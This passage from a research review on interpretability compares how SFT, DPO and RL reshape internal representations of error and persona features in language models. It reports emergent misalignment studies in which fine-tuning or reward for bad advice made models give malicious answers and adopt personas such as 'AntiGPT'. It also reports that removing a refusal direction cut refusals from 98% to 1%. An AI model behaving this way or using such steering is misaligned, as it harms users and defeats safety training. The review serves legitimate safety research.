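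In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a weak signal of this kind on factual questions. Among answers to the same question, their probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. Counting how often the model gave each answer worked at least as well. They conclude that the probe mainly shows which questions the model can answer, rather than which of its answers are right.

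The text of a solution can also reveal a lot. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracks. It scored 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, while a hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both. That gap is much smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues found on first steps, probably because complete solutions contain more clues and these features capture them better. A probe might also detect how surprising the text is to the model, which G. and Lindsey showed is something a network represents.

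Subhnil and colleagues then sampled many continuations from points along each wrong solution to find where a right answer became practically unreachable. In some solutions, a single step ruined an attempt that could have succeeded. For 81% of these, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe still estimated the chance of a right answer at 50% or more. No single probe located that step better than a rule that used only the solution's length. At 4 billion parameters, a probe trained to find the step did worse than the rule in all ten runs.

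The design of the probe also affected the results. One probe gave more confident scores to solutions in which a single step had made the right answer unreachable than to those in which it could still be reached, while another probe on the same hidden states did the opposite. A comparison of the objectives must therefore use the same kind of probe for each, and that probe may still miss errors that another would detect.

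### Error and confidence across the training stages

In the Olmo models, probe accuracy improves mainly during SFT. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on short factual statements, half of them made false by changing one detail. With a million labelled examples, the probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.111 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to about 0.096 after SFT. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.072 to about 0.062. At each size, probe error differed by no more than 0.002 between the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints.

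The improvement was larger when the probes had only 1,000 labels. At 7 billion parameters, the error fell from 0.21 to 0.16 after SFT and 0.14 after DPO. At 32 billion, it fell from 0.15 to between 0.10 and 0.11, with no further gain from DPO. SFT may therefore mostly make existing information easier to find from a few examples.

This matches the jump at SFT that Ravulapalli and Chadha found when OLMo 2 had to recall which task belonged to which entity. At the same stage, the correlation between the probe's ranking of the possible answers and the model's own ranking rose from 0.367 to 0.667. The model's output had therefore moved closer to what a probe could read, although their probe is meant to detect the right answer, not a sign that the model's own answer is wrong.

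RL on code without prior SFT gave a different result. When the prompt contained ten entity-task pairs, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of RL, while a probe on held-out examples showed no clear trend. The model seems to have become worse at using information it still represented. But in another analysis, probes refitted during RL on code lost some accuracy, so the representation may have weakened slightly too. Neither analysis suggests that RL sharpened the representation.

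Some of these signals barely change after pretraining. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, SFT and final versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each version had a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and these directions were very similar across versions. In Llama, a probe from the base model classified statements in the post-trained models about as accurately as their own probes did, differing by less than 4 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction also changed the post-trained models' true-or-false answers as effectively as adding their own.

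Post-training changed the refusal direction but largely kept the one for truth. Removing the final Llama model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction from the final model left refusals at 95%. The truth direction concerns statements the researchers supplied, so keeping it doesn't show that the model represents its own mistakes.

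The confidence of a model's output changes much more. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column below is a new calculation from their rates.

| Stage | Confident and right (%) | Confident and wrong (%) | Share of confident answers that are wrong (%) |
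|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4 |
| SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8 |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12 |
| RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13 |

Each stage made the model confident more often and made its confidence a less reliable sign that the answer was right. In Mistral 7B, a confident wrong answer had almost no lead over the runner-up through the first 85% of the layers, and then the lead grew to more than 4 logits. Confident right answers settled at similar depths.

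Du and colleagues tested whether "entropy neurons" in the final layer cause the difference in confidence before and after post-training. These neurons make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. The same neurons did this before and after post-training, with similar weights, so changes to these weights don't explain the difference. The neurons could still have become more or less active.

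Huang and colleagues offer more direct evidence about the objective. DPO keeps rewarding a wider margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so they added a cap that depends on the model's uncertainty. Over several passes of training Mistral 7B, the cap led to up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO. The form of a contrastive loss can therefore affect how well a model's confidence tracks its correctness.

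### Whether the network uses the signal

A probe can reliably detect errors from a signal that has no effect on later layers, so researchers also have to change the signal and see what the model does.

Yuan and colleagues tried this in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Removing the error direction while the model wrote its solution raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a stronger version of the intervention lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. They also copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. This cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the copied and original states equally cut it to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal.

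That conclusion is too strong. Copying a whole hidden state also replaces information about what the model has just written and what comes next, so garbled output is weak evidence about the error signal. Subtracting only the error direction was a better test. It left the smaller model at 65% and raised the larger one from 33% to 47%, though these figures probably come from few problems.

A model that can't repair an error might still use a signal about it, for example by hedging or checking its work. Yuan and colleagues did find that Qwen2.5-3B stated nearly the same confidence in wrong and right solutions (4.55 and 4.87 out of 5), but they didn't test whether changing the signal changed what the model said about its answer.

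The output scores (logits) sometimes contain this information too. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final hidden state of Pythia-1.4B and another on its logits for the possible answers. On trials the model got wrong, the hidden-state decoder found the right answer 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%. In a separate test on tracking variables in Python programs, their probe did not outperform the logits in any of six models. The value it recovered was the model's second choice, so what looks like hidden knowledge may be an answer that scored just below the one the model gave.

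### Training a model to judge its answers

If learning to favour right answers taught a model to recognise wrong ones, ordinary RL on mathematics should make it better at checking solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GRPO in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another to judge whether its own solutions were right, on an equal mix of right and wrong ones. They then had the models judge solutions by a different model.

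| Model | Before (%) | RL on answers (%) | RL on judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

RL on answers improved only the largest model's judgements and made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse. RL on judgements improved all three models' judgements and made them about as good at solving problems as RL on answers did, with average accuracies of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. Rewarding only right answers therefore didn't reliably produce an error signal that the models could use in their judgements. Chen and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it might still have sharpened a signal that the models didn't use.

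SFT can teach a model to express such a signal. Xi and colleagues had reasoning models answer factual questions and state their confidence, then replaced the stated confidence with a probe's estimate and fine-tuned the corresponding base model on the edited answers. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by confidence and calculated the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On benchmarks outside the training data, this gap fell from 0.542 to 0.113 for Qwen3-14B. When they fine-tuned on the original stated confidence instead, the model was nearly as badly calibrated as before.

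Giving all answers to a question the same average score worked slightly better still, reducing the gap to 0.099. This suggests that the model learned to estimate how likely it was to know the answer, which is useful self-knowledge, but not to detect particular errors.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) compares SFT and RL more directly, training a model to correct or retract its false claims. In one test, SFT reduced hallucination by less than a third as much as RL did. However, the SFT dataset was much smaller than the RL batches, and the SFT evaluation was incomplete and used only one random seed.

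### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains copies of one model on the same data with each objective and then compares their representations of error. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) comes close. It applies SFT, DPO and an offline version of GRPO to the same starting models, then compares their hidden states on 100 mathematics problems. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry, DPO's score fell to about 0.45 in the last third of Qwen3-4B's layers and 0.62 in the last third of Llama 3.2 3B's. SFT and a variant called RIFT stayed above 0.99. DPO therefore changed the late layers a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show whether those changes affect representations of error. The offline GRPO also doesn't use fresh samples from the model being trained, as on-policy RL does.

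A better experiment would start from one base model and one set of problems with answers that a program can check.

1. Sample many solutions to each problem from the starting model. Run SFT on the correct ones, and DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Run GRPO on the same problems with fresh samples. Add copies with shuffled labels or rewards.
2. Compare checkpoints that have moved about equally far from the starting model, with several random seeds for each objective.
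3. Fit the same kind of probe to every model, on both a shared set of solutions and the model's own. Compare right and wrong solutions only within the same problem, and subtract what a classifier can learn from the text alone.
4. Remove the error direction from each model, and a random direction of equal size as a control. Measure whether the model changes its judgement of the solution, its stated confidence or how often it backtracks, as well as its accuracy.

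Crosscoders trained on the matched models could show which features each objective changed, but researchers would still need the probes and interventions to find out whether those features track errors.

If on-policy practice matters, GRPO should produce the clearest separation between right and wrong answers to the same problem. If any contrast between right and wrong answers is enough, DPO should match GRPO, and SFT should fall behind. The results so far suggest it is more likely that all the models represent error about equally well and differ mainly in whether this representation affects what they do.

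## What changes inside when the same model is trained by SFT and by RL

Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what changed, including differences that nobody was looking for. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) diffed copies of the same base models after SFT and after RL on the same mathematics problems. They conclude that SFT adds many new features, while RL mostly adjusts existing ones. SFT probably changed these models more, but the learning rates may explain that better than the objectives do, and many of the features counted as new may not be new.

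### How a crosscoder compares models

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders, the sparse dictionaries that two or more models share. All the models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the residual stream $a^{(i)}$ of every model $i$ and computes a single list of feature activations $f_k$, none of them negative. It then reconstructs each model's residual stream with a separate set of decoder vectors $d_k^{(i)}$ and a constant $b^{(i)}$:

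$$\hat a^{(i)} = b^{(i)} + \sum_k f_k\, d_k^{(i)}$$

A feature is therefore equally active for all the models, but its decoder vector can have a different length and direction in each. Training minimises the average over tokens of

$$\sum_i \lVert a^{(i)}-\hat a^{(i)}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_k f_k\sum_i \lVert d_k^{(i)}\rVert$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature, so that only a few are active at once. If one model doesn't use a feature, its decoder vector for that feature should shrink towards zero, because the vector adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

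The relative decoder norm indicates which model a feature belongs to. For a base model and a tuned one, it is the tuned model's decoder norm for the feature divided by the sum of both models' norms. A value of 0.5 means the models share the feature, 1 means only the tuned model has it, and 0 means only the base model does. With three models, Shi and colleagues divide each model's norm by the sum of all three and call the result an attribution score. The norms below are invented.

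| Feature | Norms (base, SFT, RL) | Attribution scores | SFT against base | RL against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1, 1.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 1.0, 0.2, 1.3 | 0.40, 0.08, 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

All three models share feature A, and only the SFT model has B. SFT mostly removed D, while RL slightly strengthened it. Feature C is absent from the base model but present in both trained models. A joint dictionary shows that it is the same feature in both, whereas two separate crosscoders would show only that each model had gained a new feature.

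### The matched training runs

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on about 47,000 mathematics problems, with one pass through the problems in each run. For RL they used GRPO without a KL penalty, with eight attempts per problem and a reward for correct final answers. For SFT they used solutions written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only those that reached the right answer. The "identical data" are the problems only, since the SFT text came from another model (off-policy) and the RL text came from the model being trained (on-policy).

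| Model | MATH500 (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Both SFT and RL made the models better at mathematics, but SFT made them much worse at other tasks. RL's gains on other tasks were less consistent. On CommonsenseQA, RL didn't improve the larger model, but it avoided the loss that SFT caused. The smaller base model scored no better than guessing on these five-option questions, so its gain from RL may partly come from handling the format better.

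The crosscoders used activations from the residual stream at the middle layer. In every comparison, most features had a relative norm near 0.5. After SFT, a substantial number exceeded 0.8 and some approached 1, while others fell close to 0, as if the model had dropped them. After RL, very few were near 0 or 1. The three-model crosscoder and a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same pattern.

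Shi and colleagues trained a new crosscoder after each fifth of the training run and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model each time. Under SFT, many features stayed on the list from early in training, whereas under RL, consecutive lists shared almost no features until near the end. They conclude that SFT quickly settles on a fixed set of specialised features, while RL makes smaller changes and keeps reorganising them.

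The conclusion about RL is less certain. If RL makes hardly any feature specific to the tuned model, the top 50 will mostly be shared features whose norms differ slightly by chance, and the list would change at every checkpoint even if the model didn't. Features are also hard to match between crosscoders. Shi and colleagues warn that the same feature number may refer to different features in different crosscoders, which is why they built the three-model version.

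### Features linked to generalisation

Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. On each of five question-answering benchmarks, they selected the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. They measured how much more active each feature was at the last token in the RL model than in the base model, and kept the features whose difference was at least 20% of the largest difference. Fifty features met this threshold on all five benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B.

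They then set these features to zero in the RL models and fixed them at a high value in the base models. The table shows the percentage of the selected questions on which this made the RL model's answer wrong or the base model's answer right. They did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Benchmark | 4B, RL model now wrong | 4B, base now right | 7B, RL model now wrong | 7B, base now right |
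|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 21.2 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| SciQ | 14.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| LogiQA | 24.5 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 17.6 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 32.9 |

The choice of questions guarantees the direction of these effects, however large they look. The RL model starts with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. OpenBookQA has four options, so a base model that switched from its wrong answer to another at random would be right a third of the time, close to the 36.3% for Qwen3-4B. PIQA has only two options, so any change to the base model's answer corrects it. The 55.6% on SciQ is harder to explain by random switching.

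Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much effect any disturbance of this size would have. The features clearly affect the answers, but it is less clear that they control generalisation.

### Why shared features can look new

The L1 penalty can make a feature look specific to one model when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

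In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the model that uses it less. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $c$ to a model's residual stream whenever it is active, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $t$. Minimising $(c-t)^2+\lambda t$ gives

$$t=\max(0,\;c-\lambda/2)$$

In an invented example, a feature contributes 5 in the tuned model and 0.8 in the base model. With $\lambda=2$, the value in Shi and colleagues' runs, these contributions become 4 and 0. The relative norm is then exactly 1, even though the base model uses the feature.

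In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature in two. A feature with activation 3 and a decoder norm of 1 in both models has a penalty of $3\times(1+1)=6$, leaving out $\lambda$. Two separate features, each with activation 3 and a decoder of norm 1 for only one of the models, reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same total penalty, $3\times1+3\times1=6$. Because the loss is the same either way, a concept that hasn't changed can appear as one feature lost and another gained. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features that looked like this. The features in each pair had nearly identical directions, but one was apparently unique to the base model and the other to the chat model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so the chat model may have kept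 the concept and changed when it uses it.

To detect both problems, they ask how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations. They find the multiplier $\gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert a^{\text{base}}(x)-\gamma f_k(x)\,d_k^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2$$

and divide it by the multiplier that does the same for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both have it equally. They also replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. This puts no direct pressure on decoder norms, and splitting a shared feature now wastes a place.

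The table counts the features that each kind of crosscoder assigned to the tuned model alone. Those with a ratio above 0.6 are false.

| Models compared | L1: total | L1: false | BatchTopK: total | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
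| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues' results could have the same problem. Their two-model and three-model crosscoders both use the L1 penalty, and they report no check for false features. The last row of the table suggests that almost all of their RL-specific features could be false. The contrast between SFT and RL is more reliable than the counts, because the same penalty was used for both and the tail was still longer after SFT. But SFT could produce that tail by making existing features much stronger or weaker, without creating or deleting any.

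The correction may also go too far. Minder and colleagues point out that BatchTopK favours shared features. It selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data with known answers, this recovered more of the concepts unique to one model, but usually produced more false ones too. The zero in the RL row could thus mean that RL added nothing new, or that what it added was too small to be selected.

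### Changes in the weights

In comparisons of weights, RL seems to change a model less than SFT does. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights effectively unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15%. They count DPO as a form of RL, and it also left most weights unchanged, 81.4% in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

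These checkpoints also differ in data and training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the source of the training text matters most, because SFT on a model's own filtered answers also produced sparse changes. Two later papers point to the learning rate instead.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step, but rounding then erases most of the resulting changes. Models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which a weight $w$ changes only if it moves by roughly $|w|/256$. The usual optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008, which takes some 80 steps in the same direction at a learning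 rate of 10⁻⁶ and two at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Even when the model trained on answers up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5% of the weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match a larger model's next-token probabilities. They separately varied the learning rate and whether the text came from the small model (on-policy) or the large one (off-policy). At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed the same, and average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, only 52% to 60% of the weights stayed the same, and average performance fell by 11 to 14 points. The source of the text had much less effect on both the weights and forgetting. These results count against the popular claim that on-policy training inherently causes less forgetting,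 although on-policy text helped the models with harder versions of an arithmetic task.

Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL. This fifty-fold difference could account for much of what they found, including the SFT models' losses outside mathematics. Piskorz and colleagues saw heavy forgetting at the same rate Shi and colleagues used for SFT. We can't tell from any of the weight comparisons whether the reward itself matters, because Piskorz and colleagues trained every model on a teacher's probabilities rather than a reward.

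It is also hard to tell from the number of changed weights which representations changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse updates had nearly full rank, so they aren't confined to a few directions in activation space. Runs that differed only in random seed changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60% compared with 37% by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two RL models were almost orthogonal at every layer.

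### Features that concern the model

Shi and colleagues don't describe any of their features as being about the model itself. Their crosscoders were unlikely to find such a feature, since the text they used was general text and reasoning about mathematics, science and code.

Better candidates come from comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Among the features that passed Minder and colleagues' checks, one responds to personal questions, most strongly to those about Gemma. Its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another responds when the model lacks access to information. Its activation reached 52 for a question about the current price of gold and stayed at 0 for a question about what determines that price. Several features distinguish reasons for refusing, and one activates after the model has refused, even when the question was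 simply where Paris is.

Features of this kind can affect behaviour. When Minder and colleagues steered Gemma with a feature for harmful requests, it began by refusing to explain how to make cheese. They also took the top 3,176 BatchTopK features by relative norm and added the chat model's version of them to the base model's activations. The upper half of these features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities early in the answer, compared with 6% for the lower half.

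Most of these features still fall short of a self-representation. A question about today's gold price is recognisable from its wording, so the access feature needn't reflect anything about what Gemma knows. A fairer test would use the same wording to ask about a famous fact and an obscure one. The personal-question feature shows that the model distinguishes whom a question is about, but not that it has information about its own state. The feature that follows a refusal carries information about the model's own output, but the model could get this information by reading the refusal. The published steering examples concern other features.

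The closest match to the definition is a feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found by comparing two unrelated models. It exists in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but has no counterpart in a DeepSeek model, and steering along it made GPT-OSS say it was ChatGPT. It is a persona feature because it encodes an identity and affects what the model says about itself, but the model could have learned its name from training examples alone.

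Researchers have used diffing to find features for a model's name, its role in the conversation and its refusals. They haven't yet found one that tracks a change to the model's activations or a mistake in its reasoning. Nor can they trace any of these features to a single training objective, because Gemma's post-training combines several.

### A diff aimed at self-representations

Researchers could trace such a feature to a training objective by comparing matched copies of a model trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO. A proper test of error representations would need the same copies. Shi and colleagues' experiment did not include the DPO copy, which matters most here because Olmo began to distinguish injected concepts from controls at the DPO stage.

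The SFT and RL learning rates also need to be closer. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, GRPO became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so researchers would have to close the gap by lowering the SFT rate.

A crosscoder can only learn features that are active in its training data. That data would have to include concept injection trials with matching controls, prefilled answers, answers from both the model and other models, and questions about the model paired with the same questions about someone else. This material would still be rare, so an ordinary crosscoder would use most of its capacity on features that reconstruct everyday text.

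*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) offers a partial solution. It adds a loss for predicting the difference between two models' activations using only features outside a reserved shared set. Both models also read answers written by each, which makes the effects of training more visible. The method recovered features that controlled the trained behaviour in ten narrowly fine-tuned models. With four copies, researchers could apply the loss to each copy's difference from the starting checkpoint.

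The choice of layer matters too. Shi and colleagues and Minder and colleagues looked at a single middle layer, but the gates that help Gemma 3 27B answer the injection question are concentrated around layer 45 of 62. A crosscoder compares activations, so it can also miss a change in how later layers respond to them, as with backtracking in the DeepSeek model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

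Each candidate would therefore need causal tests in every copy, with random features for comparison. If removing a feature stopped the DPO copy from distinguishing injections from controls, and the other copies had no such feature, that would be strong evidence that DPO had built part of the detector. If all the copies had the feature but only the DPO copy used it to answer, DPO would have connected an existing representation to the model's answers.

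## Which persona features harmful training strengthens under each objective

Persona features are easier to trace to training than a detector of altered activations, because researchers can deliberately train a model into a different character and see which features change. They can do this through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, including arguments for enslaving humans.

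It is a useful test of the objectives because researchers can teach the same bad behaviour through SFT, preference training or RL.

### Bad advice by imitation and by reward

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested both SFT and RL. For SFT, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. A ninth dataset contained secure and insecure code. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then gave each copy 44 prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. A response counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the wrong-answer datasets produced misalignment, and none of the correct ones did.

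For RL, they used four of the same areas and o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering. A second model graded the answers, giving higher rewards for worse advice or more vulnerable code. Misalignment again generally rose over training. RL gives the model only a score for each answer, with no malicious text from outside that could have taught it the character. Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has.

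The two sets of experiments are only loosely matched. The starting models differ, and only one reasons before answering. Both sets used 6,000 prompts per area, generated in the same way, but the RL prompts came from an earlier version of the dataset. The researchers usually trained the SFT models for a single pass through the data, whereas for RL they took the last checkpoint before the answers became too incoherent. SFT produced misalignment in far fewer steps than RL, though SFT and RL steps are hard to compare.

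### The features that rise in GPT-4o

To find out what SFT had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They measured each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, and steered the original GPT-4o with each. Ten caused especially strong misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

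The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. It activates most on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules in chats. Several others relate to sarcasm. The table compares steering with fine-tuning on three measures, each using a separate set of prompts.

| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned overall (%) | Recommends illegal acts (%) | Gets facts wrong (%) |
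|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered, toxic persona | 57 | 54 | 0 |
| Steered, sarcastic advice | 43 | 76 | 0 |
| Steered, sarcasm and satire | 38 | 43 | 22 |
| SFT, obviously wrong health advice | 60 | 96 | 84 |
| SFT, subtly wrong health advice | 60 | 84 | 83 |
| SFT, insecure code | 20 | 14 | 12 |

Steering with the toxic persona feature alone produced almost as much misalignment as fine-tuning on bad health advice, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The increase in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main experiments. But steering with the feature didn't make GPT-4o get facts wrong, even though factual errors are much closer to what the health data taught. The feature explains the spread of bad behaviour beyond the training examples better than it explains the behaviour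 in the examples themselves.

The training data affected which other features became more active. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. All these models were trained with the same loss function, so the differences must come from the data.

Steering experiments also give direct evidence of why SFT strengthens the toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this persona lowered the loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training on wrong advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a feature the model already has, even if that feature also brings other behaviour. This fits the persona selection account.

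RL might strengthen different features from supervised fine-tuning, because it favours features that increase reward rather than those that make a given text more likely. In GPT-4o, steering with the sarcastic advice feature produced vulnerable code 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the toxic persona feature. If o3-mini has similar features, RL with a grader that rewards vulnerable code should strengthen the sarcastic advice feature more. Wang and colleagues didn't compare o3-mini's features before and after RL, so their results don't show whether this happens.

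The evidence for o3-mini comes from its written reasoning. Before this training, the model often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After RL that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", or took on an "edgy persona". Models trained this way mentioned other personas more often than those rewarded for good answers, though in fewer than a tenth of their chains of thought. This suggests that RL also brings out misaligned personas, but a model can write about a persona even if training hasn't strengthened the same internal feature as in GPT-4o.

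### The assistant features that fall

Training on bad advice also weakens features associated with the normal assistant. In a December 2025 follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. The feature with the largest drop activates on instructional web pages, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. It is also more active when the model answers a question as the assistant than when it answers the same question as the user.

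Restoring this feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and the answers stayed coherent. Removing it from the original GPT-4o had a much smaller effect. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona features drive bad behaviour, while the assistant features protect against it. It speculates that learning any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

This feature is the closest to a self-representation in these experiments, since it tracks whether the model is speaking in its own role and changes how the model answers. It doesn't necessarily carry information about whether the answer is good, though the model might have that information in some other way. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) cites earlier work in which misaligned models' assessments of themselves tracked how misaligned they were.

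### Four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the SFT experiments on four open models. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same area. Comparing the two copies excludes the effects that any training on, say, medical questions would have. The bad advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while the good advice produced at most 0.4%.

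Most of the features that changed had nothing obvious to do with alignment. Among those that did, features for jailbreak personas (characters that users invent to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models. Features for refusal, empathy, responding to a crisis and the assistant's identity fell. The researchers sorted the features by hand, using short descriptions that were mostly generated automatically, so the categories are somewhat subjective.

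They then steered the well-behaved copies with 126 of the more promising features, and 25 induced misalignment.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered (%) | Highest rate after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | propagandistic praise | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3 | 26.7 |

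Gemma 3's feature closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. The strongest features in the other models look less like a general villain, which counts against the idea that emergent misalignment always works through one "evil" direction. How much a feature rose during training didn't predict how much misalignment it caused, so a list of the features that changed most under SFT and RL would not show which ones cause the most misalignment.

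As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with random features from among those that had risen most. These caused coherent misalignment at average rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. They don't report this control for Gemma 3, which produced the 62% result, although an effect that large is unlikely to be an artifact of steering.

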